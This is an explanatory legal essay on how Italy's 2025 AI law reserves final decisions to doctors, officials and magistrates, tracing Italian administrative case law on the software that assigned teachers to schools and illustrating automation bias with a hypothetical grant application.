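# Reserving final decisions to humans in Italian medicine, justice and public administration

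## Three Italian rules that leave the decision to a person

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's first general statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Its 28 articles cover subjects including general principles, employment, research data, supervisory authorities, copyright and crime. Three of them concern people who make decisions about others. Article 7 covers doctors, Article 14 public officials, and Article 15 judges and prosecutors. All three allow AI to assist but leave the decision to a person. The law appeared in the official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) and took effect on 10 October 2025.

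A doctor may sign a diagnosis that software proposed, an official may refuse a benefit after a program has ranked the applicants, and a judge may sign a judgment that contains paragraphs from a chatbot. In each case, the law treats the decision as that person's own. Italian scholars call this a *riserva di umanità*, a reservation under which only a human office-holder may take the decision, whatever AI contributes. It is unclear whether the reservation changes anything the person does before signing or only settles whose decision it was.

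### The wording of Articles 7, 14 and 15

Under Article 7(5), AI systems in health care support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but leave untouched "the decision, which is always entrusted to those who practise the medical profession".

Article 14(2) allows public offices to use AI in an "instrumental and supporting" role when they prepare administrative acts (*provvedimenti*), the formal decisions by which a public body changes someone's legal position, such as a permit, a fine or a transfer. That use must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of "the person who remains solely responsible" for the acts and for the proceedings in which the office used AI.

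In the courts, Article 15(1) reserves for the magistrate "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", on the assessment of facts and evidence, and on the adoption of rulings. A *magistrato* in Italy is either a judge or a public prosecutor, so the rule also covers a prosecutor who weighs evidence before any trial.

The three similar provisions differ greatly in how precisely they identify who makes the decision. Article 15 names an office, while Article 7(5) names a single profession, doctors. Article 10 of the same law, which sets up a national AI platform for health care, distinguishes "health professionals" from doctors, so Parliament could have used the wider term in Article 7(5) but did not. A nurse who uses the platform receives "non-binding suggestions", but Article 7(5) does not give nurses the decision. Article 14 refers only to "the person", which could mean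 either the employee who prepares a file or the manager who signs the act.

The three rules also differ in what they reserve for humans. Article 15 is the most detailed and covers the reasoning as well as the result. A judge who lets a program settle whether a witness is credible has delegated a reserved decision, even if the judge then writes the ruling alone. Article 7 refers to "the decision" in the singular, after a list of four clinical processes, and it is unclear whether reading a scan counts as a decision or as a step towards one. Article 14 describes the role of AI and protects the official's power to decide, but does not reserve any named decision.

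Only Article 14 names a responsible person. Doctors and magistrates also answer for their decisions, but under older rules on medical and judicial liability that Articles 7 and 15 do not mention. The word "solely" in Article 14 fairly clearly means that an official cannot defend a mistake by blaming the software. The text is much less clear about whether it also protects the supplier, or the office that bought a bad system and told its staff to use it.

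Both houses of Parliament approved the same wording for all three rules. The Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) prints the version that the Senate approved in March 2025 beside the one that the Chamber of Deputies approved in June, and marks Articles 7, 14 and 15 "identical". The important change, to Article 15, came before the Senate vote. The government's original bill allowed courts to use AI "exclusively" to organise and simplify their work and to search case law and scholarship, according to the legal scholar Galgani's *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"* (2026). The final Article 15(1) drops that limit on tasks. It lists the decisions reserved to the magistrate but leaves open what AI may do in preparing them.

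### The principles around them, and the missing penalty

Two general articles provide the background. Article 1 promotes the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension", meaning centred on human beings. It also requires courts and offices to interpret the whole law in line with the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Article 3(3) more specifically requires developers and users of AI to respect human autonomy and decision-making power, prevent harm, keep systems transparent and explainable, and ensure "human oversight and intervention".

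The wording of Article 3(3) leaves its scope uncertain. It refers to AI "systems and models for general purposes", and a strict reader could conclude that this excludes a program built only to read mammograms. Article 3(5) mentions AI systems and general-purpose models separately, which favours the wider reading. Articles 7, 14 and 15 do not contain the phrase, so this doubt does not apply to them. Article 6 does limit Article 14, however, because it excludes national security and defence work, and some police work, from the whole law. People who do that work must still respect fundamental rights and the democratic process, but they are not bound by Article 3(3), which protects human decision-making.

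Article 3(5) matters more for the three reservations, because it provides that the Italian law creates no new obligations beyond those of the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. The AI Act requires human oversight (people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system) only for high-risk systems, which carry its strictest duties and include some court tools, public benefits tools and medical devices. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027, as Padella (2026) notes in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia*, a critical essay on the government's AI policy. Articles 7, 14 and 15 of the Italian law already apply and have no risk threshold, so they cover a general chatbot as much as a certified diagnostic device.

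Article 3(5), under which the law adds no obligations, seems to concern requirements on the technology and on those who build or deploy it, while the three reservations distribute powers among people, something the AI Act leaves largely to each state. This view is more plausible than the literal reading, which would reduce the three articles to a reminder. The literal reading is hard to reconcile with Article 13(2), which obliges lawyers, accountants and other professionals to tell clients what AI systems they use, because the AI Act contains no general duty of that kind.

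The government has since described the law in stronger terms than its text supports. The Governo italiano's *Relazione illustrativa atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), a report on a draft decree about police use of AI, lists "effective" human oversight among the principles that Law 132 already contains. Article 3(3) requires human oversight and intervention but omits the word "effective". The difference matters because ineffective oversight could still satisfy the article's wording.

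Law 132 sets no penalty for a doctor, official or judge who lets a machine decide in breach of Articles 7(5), 14(2) or 15(1). Article 26, which contains the law's criminal provisions, covers other conduct. It makes spreading deepfakes an offence punishable by one to five years in prison, and it creates an aggravating circumstance for crimes in which AI served as an insidious means, hindered the defence or made the consequences worse. It also raises the sentences for market manipulation and for deceiving people out of their political rights when the offender uses AI, and it punishes some unlawful copying of text and data.

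Article 24 delegated to the government the power to create further crimes, and the government has used it. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports a new offence of omitting the required human oversight of a high-risk system where the omission endangers life or safety. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, stresses that not every omission counts and that the danger must be concrete. The offence would not cover carelessly signing a tax demand that a chatbot drafted.

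A breach can have consequences even though the three articles set no penalty. A higher court can overturn a judgment, an administrative court can annul an act, and a patient can sue. In those cases, the court can use the articles as the standard for judging the human's conduct. The criminal lawyer Picotti makes a similar point about criminal law, where the rules for each sector can fill in the elements of existing offences and so help to establish or limit criminal liability. For instance, Article 7(5) makes it difficult for a doctor prosecuted for negligent injury to argue that the choice of therapy belonged to the program.

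### Support, substitution and the person in between

The reservations rest on a distinction between preparatory and substitutive uses of AI. In preparatory use, AI gathers or orders material for a decision, for example by finding precedents, transcribing a hearing or sorting applications by date. In substitutive use, the output is in effect the decision. The difference depends more on what the human does with the output than on the software. Suppose a program scores applicants for public housing. If the official treats the score as one document in the file and checks the facts behind it, the use is preparatory. If the official approves everyone above a line and rejects everyone below it, the use is substitutive, even though the official's name is on every letter.

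Galgani thinks that attempts to separate "instrumental" from "decisional" activities are uncertain and rather futile in practice, and cites the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 as evidence. Under those guidelines, a tool that only transcribes speech in court is not high-risk, but one that can also summarise it or pick out the main arguments takes on features of judging. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on the independence of judges, reached a similar view in 2025, finding it "extremely difficult to draw a line" between tools that assist judges and tools that interfere.

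Galgani therefore welcomes the removal of "exclusively" from Article 15. She thinks a ban on everything except clerical help would have pushed judges' use of AI into a grey area of hypocrisy. Her prediction about behaviour seems right, but the change also makes compliance much harder for an outsider to check, because the final text depends on what went on in the judge's mind, whereas the original bill depended on the task for which the judge used the tool.

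A human in the loop is a person who must act before an AI output takes effect, such as an officer who must approve a speed camera's fines before they are issued. Articles 7, 14 and 15 require at least this much, because they reserve certain decisions to a doctor, an official or a magistrate. Before the law was passed, administrative courts had already ruled, in litigation over an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, that a public decision may not rest on an algorithm alone. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee careful review, since an officer who approves two hundred fines in ten minutes still meets the definition.

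Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It shows when a person follows wrong advice despite having the means to notice the error. Agreement alone is not evidence of bias, since it is sensible to follow a good adviser most of the time. The bias can also lead people to miss what the machine fails to flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a shadow because the software did not mark it.

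The central difficulty for the Italian rules is that automation bias can turn a use of software that prepares a person's decision into one that replaces it. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it, while the software, the procedure and the signature stay the same.

### Five questions for the cases

The answers to five questions determine whether reserving the final decision to a person has any practical effect in a hospital, an office or a court. The text of the law contains partial answers to some of them.

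1. What is forbidden? All three articles rule out a decision that takes effect with no human behind it. None of them forbids a machine-written draft, however complete. Article 13, on the professions, goes further and requires human intellectual work to prevail in the service. The provisions on doctors, officials and magistrates contain no such test of proportion.

2. What must the human know or do before signing? The articles prescribe no step. They do not require the signatory to form a view before seeing the output, to look at the underlying file, or to give reasons for agreeing. Article 14(3) obliges administrations to adopt technical, organisational and training measures, and Article 15(4) has the Minister of Justice promote courses for magistrates. Both concern preparation in general and leave the single case alone.

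3. What record is left? Here the sectors diverge. Article 14(1) requires administrations to make the use of AI traceable and its functioning knowable to the people concerned. Article 7(3) gives patients a right to know that AI is in use, but Article 7 requires no trace of what the system advised or of whether the doctor agreed. Article 15 contains neither a duty to record nor a duty to tell the parties.

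4. Who can complain, and with what remedy? The three articles create no action of their own. Article 17 assigns civil cases about the functioning of an AI system to the ordinary tribunals, which settles where to sue and not what a claimant must prove. Anyone who suspects that a machine took the decision has to use the existing routes, and will usually need the record from the third question to get anywhere.

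5. Do people in that position depart from wrong advice? No statute can answer this. It takes experiments that give doctors, judges or officials advice the researchers know to be wrong and count how often they reject it.

The answers depend on one another. A ban on letting a program replace a person's decision means little if nobody can later tell whether it did. A record that an official always agreed with the program proves nothing unless someone also knows how often the program was wrong.

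### A rule about power, or a declaration

Lawyers can read the three articles in two opposed ways. On one reading, the articles allocate power and liability, which is a real legal effect whether or not anyone's habits change. A ministry may not buy a system that issues refusals by itself, and a hospital may not instruct its doctors to treat a program's recommendation as binding. When something goes wrong, the injured person knows whom to pursue, and the signatory cannot blame the software. Responsibility also gives the signatory a motive to check. The doctors' federation, FNOMCeO, seems to have read the law this way. Its *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), a circular to the presidents of the local medical and dental orders, presented Article 7 under the heading "medical act", which treats it as a rule about what belongs to the profession.

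The rival reading is that the articles declare a principle but change no practice. Doctors, officials and judges were already responsible for these decisions before October 2025. The law adds no procedure for making them, no penalty for giving them up and no funding. Article 14(4) requires administrations to provide the training and safeguards within existing resources, and Article 27 extends the same restriction to nearly the whole law. Galgani, who is not hostile to the text, finds that the law wavers between a symbolic and a regulatory function, most evidently in the field of justice. On this view, a busy office can comply fully by going on as before, with a person's name on decisions that the software has in fact made.

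A stronger version of this criticism is that a declaration can do harm by making someone liable who had no practical chance of catching the error, such as an official with a daily quota and no access to how the score was produced. Parliament appears to have seen this problem in another part of the law. Article 24(5)(c) told the government to consider a person's "effective level of control" over the system when setting the criteria for criminal liability. Article 14(2) makes the official solely responsible without any such condition.

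On the text alone, the allocation reading is stronger for liability, especially for officials, and the declaration reading is stronger for conduct before the signature. Courts could shift that balance. The reservation governs only blame if judges accept a signature as enough, but it also governs conduct if they annul a decision because the person who signed it had not really examined the matter.

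## The algorithm that assigned teachers, and what the administrative courts required

Years before Law 132, Italian administrative courts had to decide whether a public decision needs a human examiner, in disputes over software that assigned teachers to schools. The 2015 school reform, Law 107, authorised the Ministry of Education to hire teachers permanently under an extraordinary national plan. In 2016 the ministry ran a national round of transfers open to teachers it had just hired. It used software for both the hiring and the transfers, and teachers who ended up far from home sued over both.

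### What the software did

For the hiring plan, the program needed each teacher's place in a ranking, each teacher's preferences and the list of vacancies. Law 107 set the rule for combining them. Applicants ranked all the Italian provinces, and those qualified to support pupils with disabilities also stated whether they preferred support posts or ordinary ones. The ministry had to go through each applicant's provinces in order of preference and, within each province, consider the types of post in the applicant's preferred order. A clerk could apply this rule to one teacher in a few minutes, but applying it to the whole country is much harder because each post given to one teacher is no longer available to the next.

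The ministry filled the posts in phases. Phase B covered vacancies left in the schools' regular staff after ordinary hiring, and phase C added posts for extra teaching and for covering short absences. Teachers submitted one application for both.

In September 2015, a group of upper secondary teachers on the Bari rankings received offers in phase B for posts in provinces far from home, in subjects and types of school in which they had never worked. A few weeks later, in phase C, lower-ranked teachers got posts in their home province, in the subject and type of school they had asked for. The group complained that nobody knew how the program worked, that the decisions contained no reasons, and that no identifiable official had considered their cases. Their appeal reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, which set out these facts in Consiglio di Stato, no. 2270 (2019).

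Teachers who had entered in phase C made similar complaints about the 2016 transfers. They said the program had moved them to distant provinces even though posts were free in the provinces they had chosen. The Council of State dealt with their case in judgment no. 8472 of 2019.

An invented example shows why the missing explanation matters. Anna has 80 points in the ranking and Bruno has 55. Both live in Bari and listed it as their first choice, but the program sends Anna to Milan and gives Bruno a post in Bari. If the program filled the posts in two rounds, and Anna already had her post in Milan when the Bari vacancy opened, she should challenge the rule. If someone entered her preferences wrongly, her record needs correcting. If a programming error skipped her first choice, the code needs correcting. If Bruno has a legal priority, for example because he cares for a disabled parent, she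 has no claim. The official who answers her letter can see only the result, "Anna, Milan", and cannot tell her which explanation is right.

Bruno may have received the better post lawfully. According to Unid Professional's *Procedura mobilità docenti*, an article on a commercial site, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, has accepted that the rules may assign posts by a criterion other than score. A teacher who knows only the ranking and the outcome therefore cannot tell whether to sue.

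### The right to see the code

The teachers' union Gilda-Unams asked the ministry for the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. In September 2016 the ministry handed over a description by HPE Services, the private company that had built the program. The description listed three steps: preparing the input data, assigning areas and schools, and publishing the results. The union's lawyer objected that this was only a summary and left out some of the variables in the national agreement on transfers. He asked for the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. The ministry refused, arguing that source code was protected intellectual property and was not an "administrative document", the category covered by the Italian right of access.

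TAR Lazio (2017), the regional administrative court in Rome, rejected both arguments in judgment no. 3769 of 22 March. The program alone determined each teacher's post, so the court considered that the whole procedure, including the final decision, had merged into the program's operation. It therefore treated the software itself as an administrative act in electronic form. A private company had written the software, but the right of access extends to private documents that an office uses for a public task. Officials and teachers usually cannot read code, but the court did not see this as an obstacle, because the ministry had chosen the tool and a teacher could hire an expert.

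On intellectual property, the court distinguished reading the code from exploiting it. Copyright protects the author's economic interests, and the union wanted a copy only to defend its members. The court also found a description in plain Italian insufficient, because the company had written it about its own product and only the code could reveal programming errors. It gave the ministry 30 days to hand the code over.

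The court accepted that a program could lawfully produce "bound" decisions, in which the law dictates the result once the facts are known. It regarded assigning a teacher to a post as a decision of this kind. It left open whether a program could also produce discretionary decisions, in which the official has a choice.

Experts later analysed the code. Molise Tabloid quotes a provincial coordinator of the union as saying that the algorithm could not have worked correctly as designed. He asked why parts of the code were missing and why the programmers had used two different languages for the phases of the transfers. The union was a party to the dispute, so his account is not neutral evidence of what went wrong. Access to the code was still useful because it let the union ask about particular defects instead of complaining that the results looked odd.

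### The Lazio court's refusal to let software replace the official

In September 2018 the same section of the Lazio court went much further, upholding the teachers' claims in judgments nos. 9224 and 9230. It held that no real administrative activity had taken place because the ministry had handed the entire procedure to an "impersonal algorithm". The court repeated this reasoning in no. 6606 of 27 May 2019, which the law journal La Nuova Procedura Civile published as *No all'utilizzo di algoritmi nei procedimenti amministrativi* (2019).

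The court based its argument on Law 241 of 1990, the general statute on administrative procedure. The law entitles people affected by a decision to learn that a procedure has begun, take part in it, see the file and receive reasons. It also requires the office to name an official in charge. The court held that no program could secure these guarantees, even if its designers took account of personal circumstances, qualifications and scores. Without reasons, neither the teacher nor the judge can follow the logic of the decision, which weakens the constitutional right to go to court. The court added that neither the number of applicants nor the complexity of the procedure, however great, could justify leaving it to a machine.

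In no. 9230, the court held that even a perfectly precise program could not replace an inquiry by a human official. *Garanzie e limiti all'uso dei sistemi d'intelligenza artificiale nel procedimento amministrativo* (Tomassi, 2026) quotes the passage. On this view, the official must remain the "dominus", or master, of the procedure and may use software only as an instrument. The court kept to this position in no. 10964 of September 2019, five months after the Council of State had taken a different one. According to slides from ANCI Marche, a regional association of municipalities, the court limited automated procedures to an instrumental role within a procedure that an official conducts. Parliament later used similar words in Article 14.

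The 2017 ruling on source code fits poorly in this restrictive line of cases, although Tomassi includes it. The court accepted in 2017 that a program could determine teachers' posts, but rejected this in 2018 for the same round of transfers.

### The Council of State admits automated decisions

The Council of State first ruled on 8 April 2019, in the hiring case. It allowed the Bari teachers' appeal but did not consider automated decisions unlawful in themselves. It thought that offices should be encouraged to use software that leads directly to the final decision where the procedure is standardised, the applications are numerous, the data are certain and no discretion is involved. Such software saves time and rules out an official's negligence or bad faith. The Council described the absence of human intervention in this kind of sorting as a proper application of Article 97 of the Constitution,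 which requires good administration.

The court reasoned that people write the program's rule and the machine only applies it. The rule therefore remains a general administrative rule, even in mathematical form, and is subject to the usual principles of publicity, reasonableness and proportionality. It must also give a definite answer for every possible case, however unlikely, because a computer has no discretion to fill gaps. The administration therefore has to weigh the competing interests when it designs the program, then keep testing and updating it. Judges must be able to review how the office built the program, which data it entered, whether those data were valid, and whether the rule was reasonable.

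The ministry failed this test. The Council held that it was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts, and that this defect was sufficient. It also found the results apparently irrational and contrary to the rule on preferences in Law 107. Events during the case supported this finding. In August 2017 the Council had ordered the ministry to reconsider the teachers' posts without relying on automated processing, and a year later the regional school office corrected the assignments. People had found suitable posts where the program had not, although the vacancies may have changed in the meantime.

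The second main ruling, no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, concerned the transfers. The ministry had appealed against the Lazio court's ruling no. 9230, arguing that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of the ministry's instructions. The Council dismissed the appeal but replaced the lower court's reasons with its own. It saw no reason to limit algorithms to decisions that left the administration no discretion, since discretionary decisions, especially technical ones, could also benefit from them. It declined to apply every detail of the 1990 law on administrative procedure to automated decisions, because Parliament had written that law before the technology existed. It also distanced itself from the lower court's allusions to Orwell.

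The teachers in the hiring case had proved specific breaches of the law as well as a lack of transparency, but in the transfer case the method's lack of transparency alone was enough. The Council took the same position in nos. 8473 and 8474, and again in no. 881 of 4 February 2020.

Both courts ruled for the teachers, so their disagreement mainly affects what the ministry must do next time. The Lazio court would require an official to conduct each procedure, while the Council would let the ministry automate again if it can explain the program and someone can correct the results.

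The Lazio court has the better argument on participation. A teacher whose situation the designers did not foresee needs to be able to explain it to someone before the decision, and the Council's demand for a program that covers every case is very hard to meet. But the rules on transfers left officials no discretion. An official applying them by hand should have reached the same results, though more slowly and probably with more errors. The teachers' main complaint was that the program had failed to follow the rules, not that it had followed them too rigidly. The Council's position is therefore more convincing for bound decisions than for discretionary ones, where the law relies on an official's judgement of the individual case.

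### The three conditions, and what the office must prove

In no. 8472 the Council set out three principles for automated decisions, which it drew mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Knowability means that people have a right to know that an automated process is deciding about them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. The office must be able to disclose who wrote the program, how they developed it, which priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. It must also explain the legal rule behind the technical formula in terms that citizens and judges can understand. The supplier cannot claim confidentiality, because a company that provides tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency required of that power.

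Together with the 2017 ruling, this means that Anna needs a plain-language explanation of how the program is supposed to treat rounds, preferences and priorities. She also needs the code and her own data, so that an expert can check whether the program treated them that way.

Non-exclusivity means that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person may not be based on an automated process alone. The Council required a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting" the automatic decision. It cited *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a software risk score at sentencing, but not as the determining factor. The Council also required that the decision be attributable to the body with the legal power to make it, and that this body be able to check whether the program's results are logical and lawful.

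Non-discrimination is a separate requirement because a program can discriminate even if everyone understands how it works and a person checks its results. The office must use suitable mathematical or statistical methods, correct the causes of inaccurate data, and prevent discriminatory effects based on, for example, ethnic origin, religion, union membership or health. Preventing these effects may require correcting the input data.

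The unequal treatment that the Council found in the transfer case came from the rules, not the software. Support teachers had to stay in that type of post for five years, and the ministry did not exempt them for the extraordinary transfers, although other teachers received an exemption from their own three-year restriction. A program can apply an unequal rule correctly, so the ministry could not prove that the transfers were lawful just by showing that the program followed its instructions.

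The Council of State found that the ministry had merely assumed that the algorithm complied with the law. An administration must always prove this and explain it in technical terms. At a minimum, it must clarify what instructions it gave and how the program carried them out.

Labour courts, which normally have jurisdiction over teacher transfers, have followed the same approach. The Council of State could decide the hiring case only because the ministry had not contested jurisdiction on appeal. In decision no. 1565 of 30 May 2023, published by La Nuova Procedura Civile (2023), the Bari labour court refused to presume that a transfer procedure was lawful just because the ministry had entrusted the data to an AI system. It required proof that the system had worked according to parameters that respected the general principles of administrative action.

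In a more recent case, an office could not provide such proof. In 2020 AgID, the state agency for digital administration, announced a competition for a managerial post, and an outside company ran the written test by computer. A candidate claimed that nothing guaranteed the anonymity of the papers or ruled out later changes to them. The Council of State ordered an expert to examine the source code. On 31 December 2025 the expert reported that no conclusion was possible, because the code, the procedural specifications and the system logs were missing. In ruling no. 4520 of 2026, which ANCI Marche quotes at length, the Council found that without the code it could not establish whether the competition had been run properly or effectively review the candidate's claim. An office that outsources a decision therefore needs a contract that guarantees it access to the code and the logs.

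A program with fixed rules can meet the conditions much more easily than one that learns from data. In 2022 the Campania regional court praised algorithms as impartial because the same data always produce the same result. In that case (no. 7003), a state agency had first calculated a mountain farmer's subsidy from altitude and slope, using a published formula, and then recalculated it with a new formula that it did not disclose. Tomassi objects that the court's description is true only of programs that follow "if this, then that" rules. Machine-learning systems combine many variables in ways that may be impossible to retrace.

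The point about tracing is the stronger part of this objection, since a trained model can also return the same output every time without anyone being able to say why. An office could disclose the full code of such a system and still be unable to explain the decision to Anna. The Council of State allowed algorithms in discretionary decisions, but its first condition may exclude many of the systems that could make them.

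### Article 30 of the public contracts code

The government wrote these principles into public procurement law in 2023, two years before Article 14 of Law 132 set general rules on AI for public offices. Under Article 30 of the public contracts code, Legislative Decree 36 of 31 March 2023, contracting authorities must automate their activities where possible, including with AI. When they buy or develop such tools, they must ensure that the source code, its documentation and anything else needed to understand the tool's logic are available. Their tender documents must also provide for maintenance to correct errors and unwanted effects.

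The article then restates the Council of State's three conditions almost word for word. A business bidding in a tender has a right to know that an automated process concerns it and to receive meaningful information about the logic. The process must include a person who can check, validate or reject the automated decision. The authority must also take technical and organisational measures against discriminatory effects. Public administrations must publish a list of the automated tools they use.

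The main change is when access to the code is obtained. The union had to go to court for it after the transfers were over, whereas a contracting authority has to secure it when acquiring the tool. The requirement of a human contribution, however, is no more precise than it was in 2019. Article 30 does not specify who must check decisions, when, or how many.

In decision no. 4857 of 2025, the Council of State held that Article 30 shows a clear preference for open-source algorithms. It also held that the reasons for an algorithmic decision must refer to the source code and the mathematical model, and that the person concerned can ask to see the code, the model and the data set. This interpretation appears to go beyond the article's wording, which requires the code to be available but does not mention open-source software or the content of the reasons.

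*Intelligenza artificiale ed attività amministrativa, alla luce della legge n. 132/2025* (Manganaro, 2025) reports that the Council reaffirmed the right to information and the need for a human contribution in ruling no. 4929 of 6 June 2025. The Council added that an office cannot refuse access to documents on the ground that a fully automated algorithm is difficult to understand. In the AgID case, it considered that its statements on Article 30 in no. 4857 could evidently extend to a recruitment competition. These rulings are beginning to turn a provision on public contracts into a general standard.

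### A person in every case, or the power to correct

It is still unclear whether non-exclusivity requires a person to look at every decision. Some passages of no. 8472 suggest that it does. The Council equated the principle with having a human in the loop, without whom the machine cannot produce its result. It also relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people from decisions made without human involvement.

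Other passages of the same judgment are easier to reconcile with a power to check and correct assignments than with a duty to confirm every one. The Council again encouraged software that leads directly to the final decision. It required a human contribution "capable" of checking the result and a public body that "must be able" to verify it, but this wording does not require either to do so each time. It also accepted that people might set up or control the program before, during or after its operation. A duty to confirm every assignment would also cancel much of the time saved, which was one of the Council's main reasons for allowing the software.

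The official who answers Anna's letter may have full authority to move her back to Bari, but cannot sensibly confirm or reject the assignment without knowing what data the program used and which rule it applied. In this sense, non-exclusivity depends on knowability. Neither condition ensures that all errors are corrected. If officials review only the cases of people who complain, errors will remain in the other cases, and a teacher who cannot see how the program works has less reason to suspect a mistake.

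The Council did not have to decide how much human checking is enough, because the ministry lost both main cases on transparency grounds. The judgments of 2019 and 2020 leave open whether the ministry would have met the requirement of a human contribution if it had published the code, explained the rules clearly and given one official the power to correct thousands of assignments.

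## Public officials under Article 14

Article 14 applies to any public office that uses AI to prepare an administrative act, from a ministry to a village council. In Italy, such an act usually goes through several stages before anyone signs it, and officials can use AI at almost all of them.

### From application to signature

Law 241 of 1990, on administrative procedure, puts a case officer in charge of each file. This official checks whether the application is admissible, establishes the facts, asks for missing documents and proposes an outcome. In many offices a manager then signs the decision. The decision must state its factual and legal grounds, as they emerged from the inquiry. Before refusing an application, the office must usually tell the applicant why and allow ten days for a reply.

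Software can now read the application, search the registers, summarise the file, apply the criteria, draft the reasons and answer the applicant's objections, leaving only the signature to the official. A signature is weak evidence that anyone thought about the case. Under Law 241, a manager must explain in the act any departure from the case officer's findings, but can simply sign if they agree. Since 1993, Italian law has allowed a printed name to replace the handwritten signature on acts issued by an automated system.

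### A grant application

Suppose a region offers shops up to €10,000 to replace old refrigerators. The shop must have fewer than ten employees and must have bought the new equipment by 30 June, and the replacement must bring a "significant" energy saving. Once the office knows the facts, it has no discretion over the first two conditions, but it must use judgement on the third. Nine hundred shops apply, including a bakery with an invoice dated 11/02/2026, which in Italy means 11 February.

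In preparatory use, a program reads the attachments and fills in a form with the number of employees, the purchase date and an estimated saving, each linked to its source page. It misreads the date in the American order, as 2 November, and marks the purchase as late. The case officer opens the invoice and corrects the mistake. The program also estimates a saving of 14%. The officer compares this with the technical sheet and earlier grants, and concludes that the saving is significant.

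In substitutive use the program may be the same, but the officer has to clear 150 files a day, less than three minutes each. The screen shows "not eligible: late purchase" and a confirm button, which the officer presses. The office sends the baker the grounds for refusal. She replies that she bought the refrigerator in February. The program classes her reply as containing no new documents and drafts a sentence dismissing it, and a manager signs the whole batch.

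The officer stopped deciding when they accepted "late purchase" as a fact without opening the invoice, because the letter, the reasons and the signature all followed from that. The energy condition can lead to a worse problem. If the program treats any saving below 15% as insignificant and the officer accepts this, the software has set the criterion as well as applied it. But Law 241 requires the office itself to set and publish the criteria for grants in advance.

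The lawyer Meola (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale negli enti locali*, derives the distinction between preparatory and substitutive use directly from Article 14(2). He lists the tasks that must stay entirely human: checking sources, classifying the facts in law, giving reasons, checking the document's legality and taking final responsibility. His list is stricter than Article 14, which does not forbid an officer to adopt reasons that a machine drafted. But he is right to include checking sources, since that step failed in the bakery's case.

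Manganaro, a professor of administrative law, adds that fact-finding is not neutral, because different data can lead to different outcomes. He supports a safeguard proposed by other scholars, under which the office treats the result of an AI-assisted inquiry as a draft decision and lets the people concerned contest it. The baker would see "purchase date: 2 November" and spot the error at once. This takes little effort and lets the person who knows the facts best check them. The safeguard fails if the office then lets the program deal with her answer.

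EU data protection law may already treat the decision as made before an official signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the program's "not eligible" result could count as the decision even though an officer clicked to confirm it. That argument would help a baker who trades under her own name, but it would not help a company, because the rule protects only natural persons.

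### What the applicant can learn, and who answers

Article 14(1) imposes a duty to let people know how the AI works in general and a duty to make its use traceable in each particular case. It prescribes no form for either. An office could print "we used AI in preparing this act" at the foot of every letter, but this would not help the baker find the wrong date. She needs the output for her file, a list of the documents the program read, and a record of who checked the result and what they changed. She can ask for these under the right of access in Law 241, but that right does not help if the office never kept them.

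Some offices are filling this gap themselves. In March 2026 the secretary general of the Metropolitan City of Naples, its senior legal and administrative officer, issued a directive on AI. In discussing it, Meola recommends an internal rule under which staff declare any use of AI in the inquiry, check the sources one by one, and obtain final validation from the responsible manager. Such a rule works only for use that staff admit to, because the office cannot trace a file that an employee pastes into a public chatbot on a private phone.

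Manganaro reads Article 14(2) as making the person who drafts an act responsible for it even when AI helped, and he hopes this settles a long debate. In the bakery's case, though, the case officer drafts the act and the manager signs it. Legislative Decree 165 of 2001 gives managers the exclusive power to adopt acts, as Meola points out, while Law 241 puts the case officer in charge of the inquiry. Article 14(2) covers both "acts" and "procedures", so the most sensible reading is that each official is responsible for their own part. The manager who signs 150 refusals at once would then also be responsible for signing them in bulk.

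Article 14(3), on training and organisation, sets no hours, syllabus or deadline. Offices must also comply without new money, and slides that ANCI Marche prepared for municipal staff have the note "Rivedere Bilancio" (revise the budget) beside that clause.

If an officer spends ten minutes on the documents behind each of the 900 applications, the checks take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's work. The region bought the program to save those hours. Article 14(1) lists efficiency and shorter procedures among the purposes of using AI, but every careful check required by the spirit of Article 14(2) makes the work less efficient and the procedure longer.

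### May AI issue an act alone?

Before the law was passed, the Council of State had allowed software to produce final decisions if the office could explain the program and a person could correct the result. Manganaro argues that Parliament has now ruled out final acts adopted automatically by a machine. The wording of Article 14 supports this reading, because a system that issues refusals by itself is not "supporting" an official. The article also makes no exception for bound decisions, in which the office has no discretion or room for evaluation. German law allows full automation of such decisions where a legal provision authorises it.

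Article 14 protects the official's "decision-making power", which exists even in a bound decision because officials establish facts as well as apply rules. The bakery, for example, lost its grant over a question of fact, under a condition that left the region no choice.

The more important limit on Article 14 is the definition of AI. Article 2 of the law takes its definitions from the AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. The program that assigned teachers appears to have been such a system, so Article 14 probably would not apply to it, but the Council of State's conditions still would. The Council distinguished ordinary algorithms from AI in a 2021 judgment on a dispute over a pacemaker tender (no. 7891).

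On this reading, which seems the best one, an office may let a fixed program calculate a subsidy from a published formula and issue the result, but may not let a trained model read the invoices and issue refusals. The distinction is defensible because people chose every rule in the fixed program before it ran, whereas a trained model might read 11/02 as November without anyone having chosen that rule. The outcome is still a little odd, since the model might make fewer mistakes than the program.

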